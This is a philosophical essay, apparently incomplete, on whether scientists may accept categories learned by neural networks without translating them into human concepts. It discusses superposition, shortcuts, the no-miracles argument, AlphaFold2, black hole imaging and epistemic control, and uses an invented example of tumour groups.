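# Accepting scientific concepts found by machines without translating them into human concepts

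## Concepts, translation and acceptance

In machine learning, engineers write a procedure that adjusts a computer program until its answers match known cases, rather than writing out the rules for the task themselves. The adjusted program is called a trained model. Scientists use such models to predict the weather, the properties of molecules and the course of diseases. Many of the best predictors are neural networks, which form their own categories and variables during training. Some of these correspond to things scientists already talk about, but others have no counterpart in scientists' vocabulary, even though the predictions depend on them. Can scientists accept such a category because it predicts well, or must someone first express it in terms people already have?

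### How a network forms features

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. The bottom layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights (the strengths of its connections), adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. In symbols, unit j receives the total x_j = Σ w_ji y_i, where y_i is the output of unit i below it, and puts out y_j = f(x_j). The top layer gives the answer. The units in between are called "hidden" because neither the input nor the desired answer specifies what they should do.

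*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the training procedure that most later networks use to set their weights. The weights start at small random values. The network produces outputs for the training cases, and the procedure measures the total error, E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is an output the network gave and d is the output it should have given. The procedure then works backwards from the top layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would change E, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces E. These steps are repeated, and nobody specifies at any point what a hidden unit should represent.

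The example in the 1986 paper uses two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same shape and twelve members each. Together they yield 104 facts about relationships such as aunt, father and nephew. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated anyone's nationality or age. After training the network with 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Rumelhart and colleagues inspected the six hidden units that received information about the person. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network also gave correct answers for the four facts left out of training.

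People supplied the words "nationality" and "generation" when they read the weights afterwards, and the network would have answered just as well if nobody had looked. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), which used the same family trees, describes the units without having to settle whether a network understands what "old" means. One can list the people for whom a unit is active, which treats the unit as a way of dividing everybody into two sets. A good collection of units is one whose divisions, named or not, make the regularities of the subject easy to express.

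In larger networks, single units seldom match single concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses one unit in an image network that seems to respond to cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. In another image network, researchers could link up to 37 units to the concept "airplane". When researchers removed units that seemed to stand for a concept, performance on individual classes of image fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. So a *feature*, a pattern in the input that the network has become sensitive to, usually involves many units, and each unit usually contributes to many features.

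The leading explanation is that a network has more features to store than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Each feature can be pictured as a direction in a space with one axis per unit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions, where the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon and neighbours are 72° apart. A feature's strength is measured by how far the network's current state extends along that feature's direction. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, the measurement for each is 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the other. This is tolerable as long as few features are present at once, which is normally the case when there are very many features and each is rare.

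Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a unit may also look mixed when the directions are at right angles to one another, with no crowding, but do not line up with the axes of single units. In either case, researchers cannot identify a large network's features by examining its units one at a time, and have to estimate the features by indirect methods. This is a large part of a model's *opacity*, which means that people cannot follow or interpret its workings or the features it has learned.

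### Machine concepts and human concepts

Training reinforces whatever lowers a network's error, and people have little control over what that is. Freiesleben imagines a network that learns to tell sweaters from shoes. It might use overall shape, which defines the two classes, or pleats and laces, which people also notice. It might instead use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people do not use, or a background colour that happened to appear with the sweaters in the training photographs. Any of these would lower the error, and Freiesleben suspects that most concepts useful for pure prediction are ones people do not use.

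A *machine concept* is a category or variable that a trained model has formed and relies on in its predictions. Such a variable is often a *latent variable*, a number that summarises the model's input and that the model computes internally rather than being given in the data. Barez and colleagues define "concept" broadly enough to include both categories and variables of this kind, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that may have no natural description in human language.

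A model relies on information only if that information affects what the model does. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that an internal state can carry relevant information, in a form that would be easy to read out, and still have no effect on what the system does. Showing that a network contains information about a patient's age therefore does not show that its predictions depend on age. Freiesleben accordingly holds that part of a model represents a concept only if the part becomes active when the concept applies, and removing or altering the part removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction.

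Philosophers disagree over whether such features should be called "concepts", but the term "machine concept" does not imply that the model understands anything. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, treats having a concept as an ability that requires neither consciousness nor mental states.

A *human concept*, in Freiesleben's definition, is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively, so a notion shared by only a dozen specialists qualifies. The stock of human concepts changes over time. A century ago nobody had the concept "smartphone", and now children learn it. People who hunted 100,000 years ago probably had a rich set of hunting concepts that nobody understands any more. So a machine concept that is unfamiliar now may not stay unfamiliar. A concept can also be both human and machine, as when the network that learned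 to track generations formed a concept people already had.

### An invented example: five groups of tumours

Suppose a hospital trains a network on 4,000 tumour samples, using measurements of each sample's gene activity and how long the patient lived. The network sorts the tumours into five groups, A to E, and a patient's group predicts survival well. Groups A, B and C match types of tumour that pathologists already distinguish, but D and E don't match any known type.

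*Translating* group D would mean stating what it is in terms scientists already have, perhaps as "tumours with these overactive genes and few immune cells". *Teaching* it would mean training pathologists to use the new category correctly, for example by showing them hundreds of samples and correcting their mistakes, whether or not anyone could define it in the old terms. The hospital could also do neither, and simply run each new sample through the network, read off the letter and plan the treatment accordingly, without anyone understanding the group.

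Räz draws on the philosophical distinction between a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) and its meaning, which includes what follows from it. The meaning of "cat", for instance, includes being an animal and usually having fur and four legs. A hospital that only reads off letters has access to the extension of D, one sample at a time, but knows almost nothing of its meaning. A pathologist who had learned the concept would know what else to expect of a D tumour.

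The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn concepts they cannot translate whenever a theory changes deeply enough. Kuhn (1983) claims in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that words such as "force", "mass" and "element" often change their meaning along with the theory, and that some terms of one theory then cannot be defined in the words of its rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn came upon the problem as a student, when passages of Aristotle's physics seemed to be nonsense. They made sense once Kuhn read "motion" as covering growth and decay as well as change of place.

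Critics asked how Kuhn could explain the old ideas in modern English if they resist translation. According to Melogno (2020), Kuhn separated interpretation from translation in 1983 to answer objections from the philosophers Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam. An interpreter learns to use the foreign term, as a child learns a first language, and may succeed without finding an equivalent in their own language. However, Kuhn's cases all concern theories that people made, so every concept in them had already been in somebody's head, which is not true of Group D. Group D might even prove to be an *alien concept*, one that people can neither translate nor learn.

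### What a successful prediction can mean

"The network predicts survival well" can describe results of very different strength. The usual check is a *held-out test*, on data from the same source as the training data but not used in training. The hospital might train on 3,200 of its samples and test on the other 800. Rumelhart and colleagues ran a very small test of this kind with the four family-tree facts they kept out of training.

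A held-out test detects a network that has merely memorised its cases, but not one that relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts well in the available data only because of how people collected them. The standard example, which Freiesleben repeats, is a classifier that may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If all the wolves in the collection stand in snow, so do those in the held-out photographs.

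Something similar could explain group E. Suppose samples from the emergency ward, where patients arrive sicker, wait longer to be frozen, and the delay alters the measured gene activity. Group E might then consist of the samples frozen late. The pattern would be an *artefact* of how the samples were handled, not a feature of the tumours. It would also be a shortcut, since late freezing predicts early death only because of how this hospital runs its wards. Membership of E would still predict survival about as well in the 800 held-out samples as in the other 3,200.

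Data from a new source provide a harder test. If E meant "frozen late", it would probably stop predicting survival at a hospital with different freezers and routines, unless that hospital happened to share the first one's habits. But this test still checks the same prediction on the same kind of case. A *novel prediction* is a correct prediction about a kind of case that played no part in building the model or theory. Suppose a researcher predicts that group D, which the network formed from gene activity and survival, will also separate patients who respond to a certain drug from those who do not, although none of the 4,000 patients had ever taken it. If the prediction is correct, it is much harder to attribute the success to how the hospital collected its samples.

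Räz cautions that models which predict successfully do not necessarily represent their subject adequately. *Link uncertainty* is the philosophical term for a lack of evidence connecting what a model has learned to the phenomenon it predicts. It differs from opacity, and each can occur without the other. Someone might remove much of the opacity by discovering exactly which genes the network uses to assign a sample to E, and still not know whether those genes reflect a disease or a delay in freezing the sample. Conversely, years of laboratory work might firmly establish that group D is related to the course of the illness without revealing how the network identified the group.

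### Two kinds of acceptance

*Acceptance as a tool* means relying on group D for prediction or classification without believing that it picks out anything real. *Acceptance as real* means believing that D picks out a feature of the world. A doctor deciding how often to scan a patient needs only to accept D as a tool, but a biologist who spends five years looking for the cause of D tumours is relying on D being real. Mistakes also affect them differently. If E really means "frozen late", the doctor's forecasts may stay accurate for as long as the wards keep their routines, but the biologist's search for the cause of E could never have succeeded.

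Four positions differ on whether doctors may use groups D and E, whether biologists should believe in them, and whether either must wait until someone can say what the groups are. The first is that predictive success is enough, whether or not anyone can describe the groups. The second, stricter position is that both groups should stay out of science until someone has stated in existing terms what sets them apart. The third is that outside evidence should decide, so whether people can read the network matters less than whether independent observations and experiments tie the groups to the disease. The fourth is that biologists should learn D and E as new concepts, from examples and by using them, and stop expecting to describe them in the old vocabulary.

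## The case that predictive success is enough

Some people who think predictive success is enough would accept the invented hospital's groups D and E only as tools. Others also take the success as a reason to believe that the network has captured something true about tumours. The case for using the groups only as tools needs fewer assumptions, so it comes first.

### Prediction as the aim of statistics

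In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes a consulting job from the 1970s. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a quick way to tell whether a compound contains chlorine from its mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into when bombarded. Breiman had the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 to build a decision tree (a branching series of yes–no questions) and kept 5,000 for testing. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he later described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what model of the data lay behind it.

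Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians assumed a model of how nature produces the data, fitted it to the data and drew conclusions about the world from it. He objected that such conclusions are really about the model, and may be false if the model imitates nature badly. The most direct check is to compare the model's predictions with what actually happens. So even someone who prefers a model they can interpret needs to know that it predicts well before trusting their interpretation.

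Readable models also tended to predict worse. Breiman compared single decision trees with "random forests", which take a vote among many trees. The forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a test of recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, though it barely helped on diabetes data (25.3% to 24.2%). The votes of a hundred trees are much harder to follow than a single tree. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, disputes that accuracy requires giving up simplicity, and thinks Breiman lacked the computing power to see this. The argument for prediction alone matters where scientists have looked for a simple model that predicts equally well and not found one.

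Breiman advised getting an accurate predictor first and then trying to understand why it works. *Statistical modeling* (Christensen, 2021), a set of lecture slides on the debate, sums up Breiman's goal as accurate information rather than interpretability. The slides also list the statistician David Cox's reply that some models are useful even though they predict little or nothing.

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, distinguishes *identifying* a rule from *imitating* it in *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*. Suppose each rule in a family is picked out by a setting α of its parameters, and let α₀ be the best setting. According to Vapnik, the goal in classical statistics is to identify the best rule by finding an α close to α₀. The goal in his own theory is only to imitate that rule by making R(α) − R(α₀) small, where R(α) is the average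 error expected on new cases. Two very different settings can have almost the same expected error, so a rule can predict almost as well as the best one even if its parameters are very different.

Vapnik also doubts that good rules are simple. In an interview quoted in the web post *Link*, he mentions a classification problem on which 15,000 training examples gave 85–87% accuracy and 500,000 gave 98%, and infers that no rule with only a few parameters would have done as well. Cherkassky, in *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, draws a stronger conclusion from Vapnik's work. Inferring a rule from data is an "ill-posed" problem, meaning that the data don't determine a single answer, so Cherkassky holds that realism is impossible and that treating models as instruments is the sound position. That seems hasty, because although many rules may fit one set of data, scientists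 can often run a different experiment that eliminates some of them.

Many scientists have since moved in Breiman's direction. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications that mentioned at least one. Since about 2015, work using deep learning (networks with many layers) has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every domain. In the health and social sciences, where researchers used to insist on readable methods, work using linear and logistic regression now grows more slowly than the literature. These counts measure only use, and scientists may use a model without believing in what it contains.

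### Naked prediction

In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2018), the statistician Giles Hooker and the philosopher Cliff Hooker ask whether science needs anything besides prediction. They use the term "naked prediction" for numbers that come with no account of what exists in the world to produce them. They propose that any further aim of science should add something valuable that prediction doesn't already provide.

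Several familiar aims have trouble meeting this standard. A physicist who knows what force holds our solar system together can apply that knowledge at once to another one, an apparent advantage over a network trained on our own planets. But in any practical use, the physicist needs only the predictions for the new system, and a machine could learn those too. People also use theories to work out which outcomes are possible and which are necessary. This makes prediction easier for humans, but a machine may be able to predict without it. Hooker and Hooker argue similarly that a machine with no limits on what it can learn would capture the same relationships between inputs and outputs as a unified theory, without the unification.

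These replies assume that the machine already has the data. The physicist can predict the motion of the second solar system before anyone has recorded much of it, while the machine has to wait for the records. Hooker and Hooker concede that a predictor with no theory could be sure of missing nothing only with every possible input and unlimited internal detail, which no finite being could provide. They also raise a possible exception. Some systems switch abruptly to a different kind of behaviour, and an extremely small difference can determine whether they do. Because computers round numbers, a learned predictor might miss the switch. They do not regard this argument as final.

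They then imagine that Newton had failed to find the law of gravity but could train a machine on astronomical records. The machine might predict the planets' movements well using numerical relationships that would take hundreds of pages to print. No human could use these as a concept of gravity, but a Martian might do so comfortably, which raises the question of whether the model would then be interpretable. Perhaps "interpretable" means only "convenient for creatures whose perception evolved as ours did". The philosopher W. V. Quine suspected something similar about our sense of which things are alike.

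Hooker and Hooker remain realists because they think knowing what the world is made of is valuable in itself. That is a reason for the hospital to keep studying group D, but not for doctors to stop using it in the meantime.

### Schwartz on the limits of human concepts

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Matthew Schwartz thinks that even the wish to understand in human terms reflects "anthropocentric bias", and that people should get used to the idea that some machine concepts will stay beyond their understanding.

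Part of the argument concerns size. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and a cat's about 10 trillion, while PaLM, a large language model that Google built in 2022, had 540 billion parameters. Schwartz estimated that such models were growing tenfold a year, whereas our ancestors' brains took 10 million years to triple. At that rate, Schwartz expected models to pass 100 trillion parameters within a few years, but admits that the comparison with brains is crude. Even if the figures are right, we can't infer from them how much of what a larger system has learned could be taught to a smaller one.

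Schwartz's most important empirical premise is that a network trained to recognise particles such as top quarks always does better than the few readable quantities physicists can extract from it alone. Schwartz regards this extra performance as the whole point of using the machine. Schwartz also expects the gap to keep growing, though this is a forecast.

The remaining premises are philosophical. Schwartz suggests that symmetries and good notation matter in physics largely because humans think in small, manageable blocks. Electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity. A machine may have little use for these aids, and may rely on more powerful concepts that no human will ever grasp. This is a conjecture, with no example of such a concept to support it. Schwartz also points out that science has already made people accept that the Earth is neither at the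 centre of the solar system nor six thousand years old, but treating the loss of understanding as another step of the same kind is only an analogy.

If the claim about performance is right, existing translations are incomplete. That doesn't show that any concept is alien, because extracting readable quantities from a network is an attempt at translation, and people may still be able to learn what they can't translate. Schwartz remarks that we shouldn't be expected to teach calculus to a cat, but it is disputed whether machines' concepts are as far beyond us as calculus is beyond cats.

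Whether it is biased to want human terms also depends on why someone wants them. Wanting nature to suit the human mind may well be anthropocentric. But a pathologist who asks whether group E is really just the samples that were frozen late is looking for a mistake, and any user of the network, human or not, would have the same reason to look.

### The no-miracles argument for AI

Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least roughly true. Their best-known argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward in 1975, is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no-miracles argument apply to AI?*, extend this argument to machine learning.

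Rowbottom and colleagues first repair a flaw in the argument. The chance that a successful theory is true depends partly on how common true theories are, which the argument ignores. They therefore use the share of theories in a field that succeed, which scientists can at least try to count. Suppose roughly true theories succeed 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. If 30 theories in every 100 succeed, then 25 of the 100 must be roughly true, because 25 × 0.9 + 75 × 0.1 = 30. Those 25 account for 22.5 of the 30 successes, so a successful theory has a 75% chance of being roughly true. If only 15 in 100 succeed, the chance is 37.5%.

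The version for AI has two premises and a conclusion, all of which take into account how often AI systems in the field succeed:

- A system that accurately represents its target is likely to predict successfully.
- A system that does not accurately represent its target is unlikely to predict successfully.
- Therefore, a system that predicts successfully probably represents its target accurately.

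"Accurately represents" replaces "is roughly true" because a network contains no sentences to be true or false, but it can be accurate, as a map can. Some philosophers object that nothing represents anything unless a person intends it to. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that, on widely held theories of the mind, brain states represent things through their causes, structure or function, without anyone intending them to. On those theories, a network's states can too. A reader who rejects those theories can reject the argument at this step.

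One could also reply that a network succeeds simply because training selected it for success. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that training explains how we came to have a successful network, but not what about the network makes it succeed. An identical network that had never been trained would predict just as well.

The claim is only that the argument for AI is as good as the standard one, so someone who finds the conclusion absurd could take that as a reason to reject both arguments.

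The second premise is open to doubt when "success" means passing a held-out test. Group E would pass such a test even though it represents the hospital's freezers better than its tumours. Rowbottom and colleagues avoid this case by considering only systems with many successful novel predictions, but few models in use have been tested so thoroughly. It is also hard to find out what share of systems succeed, because developers discard many failed models without reporting them. A lower success rate can make a probable conclusion improbable, as in the worked figures.

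### AlphaFold2 and the features inside it

Rowbottom and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It debuted in 2020 at CASP14, a competition that compares predicted structures with experimental ones. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a typical atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. In 2026, Méndez Isla and colleagues treated the 50-year-old problem of predicting protein structure as solved, and mentioned that AI researchers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

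AlphaFold2 works out a protein's structure rather than simply looking up similar proteins in its training data. One part, the Evoformer, compares the protein's sequence with those of evolutionarily related proteins and makes a first estimate of which parts of the protein lie close together. Another part turns this estimate into a structure and refines it in repeated steps. The designers built in much human knowledge, for example that related proteins fold in similar ways and that distances must obey the rules of geometry. Scientists know much less about what the system learned beyond that. To find out which components matter, the designers removed them one at a time and measured how much performance fell, but this doesn't show what the components learned.

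If the no-miracles argument works anywhere, it should work for AlphaFold2. It supports the claim that the system as a whole represents protein structure accurately, but as Rowbottom and colleagues point out, it doesn't show *how* the system does so. The easiest part of the content to believe in is the positions of the atoms, a concept chemists had long before AlphaFold2. So the best example of predictive success mainly supports belief in something already expressed in human terms.

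A network's predictive success is not enough to justify belief in any one feature inside it, as one of Rowbottom and colleagues' own examples shows. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and astronomers then discovered Neptune. His calculation used Newton's law of gravity and the Titius–Bode law, a supposed pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, which suggested that the unseen planet's orbit would be about twice as large as that of Uranus. The Titius–Bode law is not even roughly true. Le Verrier relied on it, so a component can be wrong even when a successful prediction depends on it. Scientists have also dropped other concepts that had been successful.

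Breiman found a similar problem when he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights. He got 32 different solutions with about the same test error, and called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If low error were enough to justify belief in the features of one solution, it would also justify belief in those of the other 31, even where they implied that different inputs matter. Larger networks may agree with one another more often, and a feature that kept appearing would be more credible, but its repeated appearance would add support that the original network's success could not provide alone.

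### What entitles scientists to trust an opaque predictor

Someone who accepts group D only as a tool can ignore the dispute about realism, but they still need a reason to expect the network to be right about future patients. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what could justify that expectation.

Duede finds past accuracy, the obvious reason to trust a model, insufficient. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on tests but behave quite differently once people use them. In many fields, extreme cases are also far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set leaves out many kinds of unusual case. Scientists could inspect a readable model for signs of when it will fail, but they can't do this with an opaque one.

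Scientists trust some instruments they don't understand. Seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without knowing why lenses magnify. Duede argues that they could do so because a physical process connected the telescope to the sky, and once they had found the conditions in which it worked, it would keep working in those conditions. The output of a network is instead a mathematical function of whatever numbers someone feeds in. In that respect a network looks more like a computer simulation, but the people who run a simulation know the principles behind each step and could in theory do the calculation by hand. People who use a trained network can also follow the arithmetic, but they don't know what principle it implements or when that principle holds.

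Trusting a network's answers is different from trusting an expert. A physicist may reasonably believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is proved, but only because somebody can check the proof. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons for its answers, nobody could examine them in this way.

Early users of the thermometer arguably also had only a good record to go on. But mercury expands with heat in every hospital, whereas late freezing predicts early death only in hospitals with similar routines. A network's arithmetic is as dependable as mercury's expansion, but the connection between its inputs and the disease may not hold when conditions change.

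Duede thinks scientists' trust in such models can be justified, but on a new basis that philosophers have yet to work out. The most promising source of that justification is experiments on the models themselves, although the methods are still immature.

### Opaque methods in black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, are more willing to accept an algorithm's results on the basis of its performance. They draw on *computational reliabilism*, the view that people may believe an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they understand how it works. They then ask what it takes to show that an algorithm is reliable in black hole imaging, an unusually difficult field.

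The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world so that they act like a single dish the size of the Earth. Large gaps between the telescopes make the data sparse, so very different images can fit the data equally well. Imaging algorithms fill the gaps with assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, the team compared the results of several algorithms. A ring appeared consistently, so they accepted it. The positions of bright spots on the ring changed with the method, so they treated the spots as artefacts.

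The official images have not used machine learning so far, but the team has a growing backlog. An image published in 2025 used data from 2021, and more telescopes may join the array. Doboszewski and Elder would allow opaque methods to help if researchers train them on a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and keep track of any biases. Researchers should also test the methods in areas they have already studied by other means. In new areas, the results should agree with those of independent methods.

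Astronomers who searched Hubble Space Telescope images for asteroid trails, for example, did not need to know how their classifier worked, because they could look at each candidate themselves. They trained the opaque classifier on 1,488 trails marked by more than 11,000 volunteers. It found 2,487 new candidates in the full archive, and the astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them, or about two thirds.

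A case from cosmology is less encouraging. Researchers trained networks on simulated universes to estimate the overall density of matter from the properties of a single galaxy, and the estimates were accurate to within about 10%. But networks trained on one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another set, and vice versa. Nobody could easily tell what the networks had learned that made them fail. If the researchers had tested the networks only on held-out galaxies from the same simulations, they would have missed the failure.

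Understanding every step of a method does not guarantee that it avoids such trouble. An imaging method called PRIMO, which is comparatively transparent and does not use a neural network, produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. It fills gaps in the data with patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes. But no single simulation of this type matches all eleven observational constraints on the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy. PRIMO could therefore give biased results for that black hole.

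This supports the predictivist's view that scientists can trust a method they cannot interpret, but it gives less support to the view that predictive success alone is enough. Doboszewski and Elder would not trust a discovery that rested mainly on machine learning unless there was independent evidence for it or a separate argument that the method was reliable. A defender of predictive success can easily accept a demand for broader training data and harder tests. Requiring agreement with independent methods is a bigger concession, because the evidence then has to come from outside the network.

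## The case for requiring translation

Few people defend the strict rule that groups D and E must stay out of science until someone has translated them. But many scientists and philosophers believe that science should produce understanding, that people must be able to check its results, or that a concept is of little use until it connects with other concepts, and these views seem to lead to the rule. They are good reasons to want a translation, but it is less clear that they are reasons to reject a category that lacks one.

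### Understanding as an aim of science

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) consider a machine that could correctly predict the result of any experiment in physics, chemistry or biology. They think it would transform science but still leave scientists dissatisfied, because scientists would want to understand how it reached its answers.

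The philosopher Carl Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of scientific work rather than one of its aims. Krenn and colleagues therefore adopt a definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that does not depend on anyone's feelings. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, without working out by how much. By this standard, AlphaFold2's predictions did not in themselves add to scientists' understanding of proteins. Discovering the best possible battery material would not add to understanding either if chemists could not use the principle behind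 it anywhere else.

Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI and other advanced computing in reaching such understanding:

- As a *computational microscope*, a computer provides information that experiments cannot yet reach. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, changed biologists' view of what the sugars on such proteins do.
- As a *source of inspiration*, it produces surprises for people to make sense of. A computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected dense NH₃. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid–base chemistry, and the idea now helps chemists think about other matter under high pressure without a simulation.
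- As an *agent of understanding*, it would itself generalise from what it found and apply the ideas to new phenomena. Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists and found no example of this in 2022.

The ammonia case is a translation in the strict sense, since chemists described a new finding with an old term.

Krenn and colleagues propose that a machine has understood something if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. In their test, a teacher, who may be a human or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher understands the theory.

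They treat the ability to teach as enough to show understanding. They also claim the converse, that a machine which truly understands something should always be able to explain it, however far its understanding exceeds that of human experts. The converse doesn't follow. Someone who can teach chess well presumably understands chess, but a brilliant player may be a hopeless teacher. Schwartz, who compared people learning from future machines to a cat learning calculus, would reject the converse. The student in the test may also learn new concepts from the teacher, so passing it shows that a machine can teach its concepts, not that anyone can restate them in the old vocabulary.

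Krenn has since become less confident. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe several attempts to learn from experiments that computers designed. Krenn's group usually needed weeks to understand such a design. In 2021 they introduced the algorithm Theseus, which represents quantum optics experiments as graphs and removes whatever is unnecessary. Physicists could then often see at once why a design worked and apply the idea elsewhere. The group later used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, and found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than those physicists had developed over decades. After half a year of analysis, the group could calculate that the designs would work but still did not understand the idea behind them.

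These detectors are a problem for the strict view. A design is something an AI produced rather than a concept inside it, but the same points apply to concepts. Physicists can describe each detector in existing terms well enough to calculate its performance, even if they can't explain why it works, so a description in familiar words doesn't guarantee understanding. And if tests confirmed that one of the detectors was more sensitive, it would be odd to refuse to build it because nobody could explain how it worked.

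Krenn and Champion now say it is uncertain whether people will ever fully understand a superhuman system's solutions as the system itself would. They propose building a "Teacher AI" to explain discoveries through diagrams, new examples and exercises. They also concede that the 2022 test can't work on a large scale. They would prefer a measure of understanding that a computer could calculate and that would apply equally to humans and machines. Such a measure would move further away from requiring human terms.

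Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, come closer to asking for translation. They call understanding nature the central aim of science, and consider it a challenge to express machine discoveries in a vocabulary that human scientists can recognise. But they expect machines to make some discoveries before people understand them. On this view, a discovery counts as one before scientists have finished translating it. Krenn and colleagues likewise list understanding as one aim alongside explanation, description and prediction, and a category may serve one of these aims long before it serves the others.

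Understanding may not require an explanation. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, observes that philosophers writing about AI have mostly limited themselves to explanatory understanding. A pathologist could understand D tumours in a practical sense, knowing how they usually behave and what to do about them, without being able to say what causes them.

### Opacity and scrutiny

People also want translations so they can catch mistakes. The philosopher Paul Humphreys worried about this long before the current generation of networks. Telescopes and microscopes had already taken over some of the work of human senses, but he thought computational methods would go much further and "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) starts from this remark.

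Humphreys called a process "essentially epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) uses a more practical version, in which a process is opaque if whoever is responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. That would include a calculation that someone could check if they had a century to do it.

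*Representational opacity* concerns what a network's internal states stand for. In an ordinary scientific model, most parts stand for something in particular. A model of an epidemic might have one number for the rate of infection and another for the length of the illness. A network's representations are instead *distributed* over many units. They are also *implicit*, meaning that people have to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. Ratti quotes Alvarado and Humphreys, who ask in *Big data, thick mediation, and representational opacity* whether some of these representations are "permanently unknowable".

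Humphreys called science in which people and machines work together a "hybrid scenario". People stay involved by translating the relevant parts of the machine's work into the language of their field. Where the translation fails, they can no longer judge that work on their own terms. Humphreys was mainly describing a change in science, and thought that a theory of knowledge centred only on humans might no longer fit it. A defender of translation must also argue that scientists should resist the change.

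Ratti describes what is at stake as "epistemic control", an idea adapted from an account of human control over autonomous weapons. A method can meet its two conditions to a greater or lesser degree. *Tracking* means that the method meets the standards of the field and that scientists can establish this. *Tracing* means that at least one scientist can follow how the method arrives at its results. The polymerase chain reaction, the standard technique for copying DNA, illustrates both conditions. Biologists have benchmarks for each step, from separating the strands to detecting the copies, so they can check whether a laboratory meets them. They can also explain how the steps led to a particular result.

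Networks can fail at both tracking and tracing. A network that classifies scans as cancerous by a shortcut, instead of by medical standards, fails at tracking, and doctors who can't interpret its features may not notice. Adversarial attacks, in which someone changes a few pixels and the network's performance drops, show a failure of tracing, because they are hard to anticipate when nobody can follow the computation closely enough. Psychiatrists who choose a model's features by hand, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, can say how they got each one and why it matters, but they often can't do this for features that a network constructs from the same scans.

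Ratti doesn't claim that control guarantees success. Scientists may be able to follow a procedure and still discover that it is a bad one. But the chance to discover such mistakes is the stronger half of the case for translation. For example, a colleague from the emergency ward who hears that group E consists of tumours with a certain pattern of damaged genetic material may reply that leaving samples on a trolley causes this damage. The colleague couldn't raise that objection after hearing only the name "group E".

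The argument supports a somewhat weaker rule than the strict one. Tracing requires only that someone in the field can follow the method. A pathologist who had learned group E from examples might also notice that its members all came from the same ward. Scientists can detect some shortcuts without interpreting the network, by testing it at another hospital. Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the loss, because how much control scientists need depends on their goal.

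### Connecting a category to the rest of science

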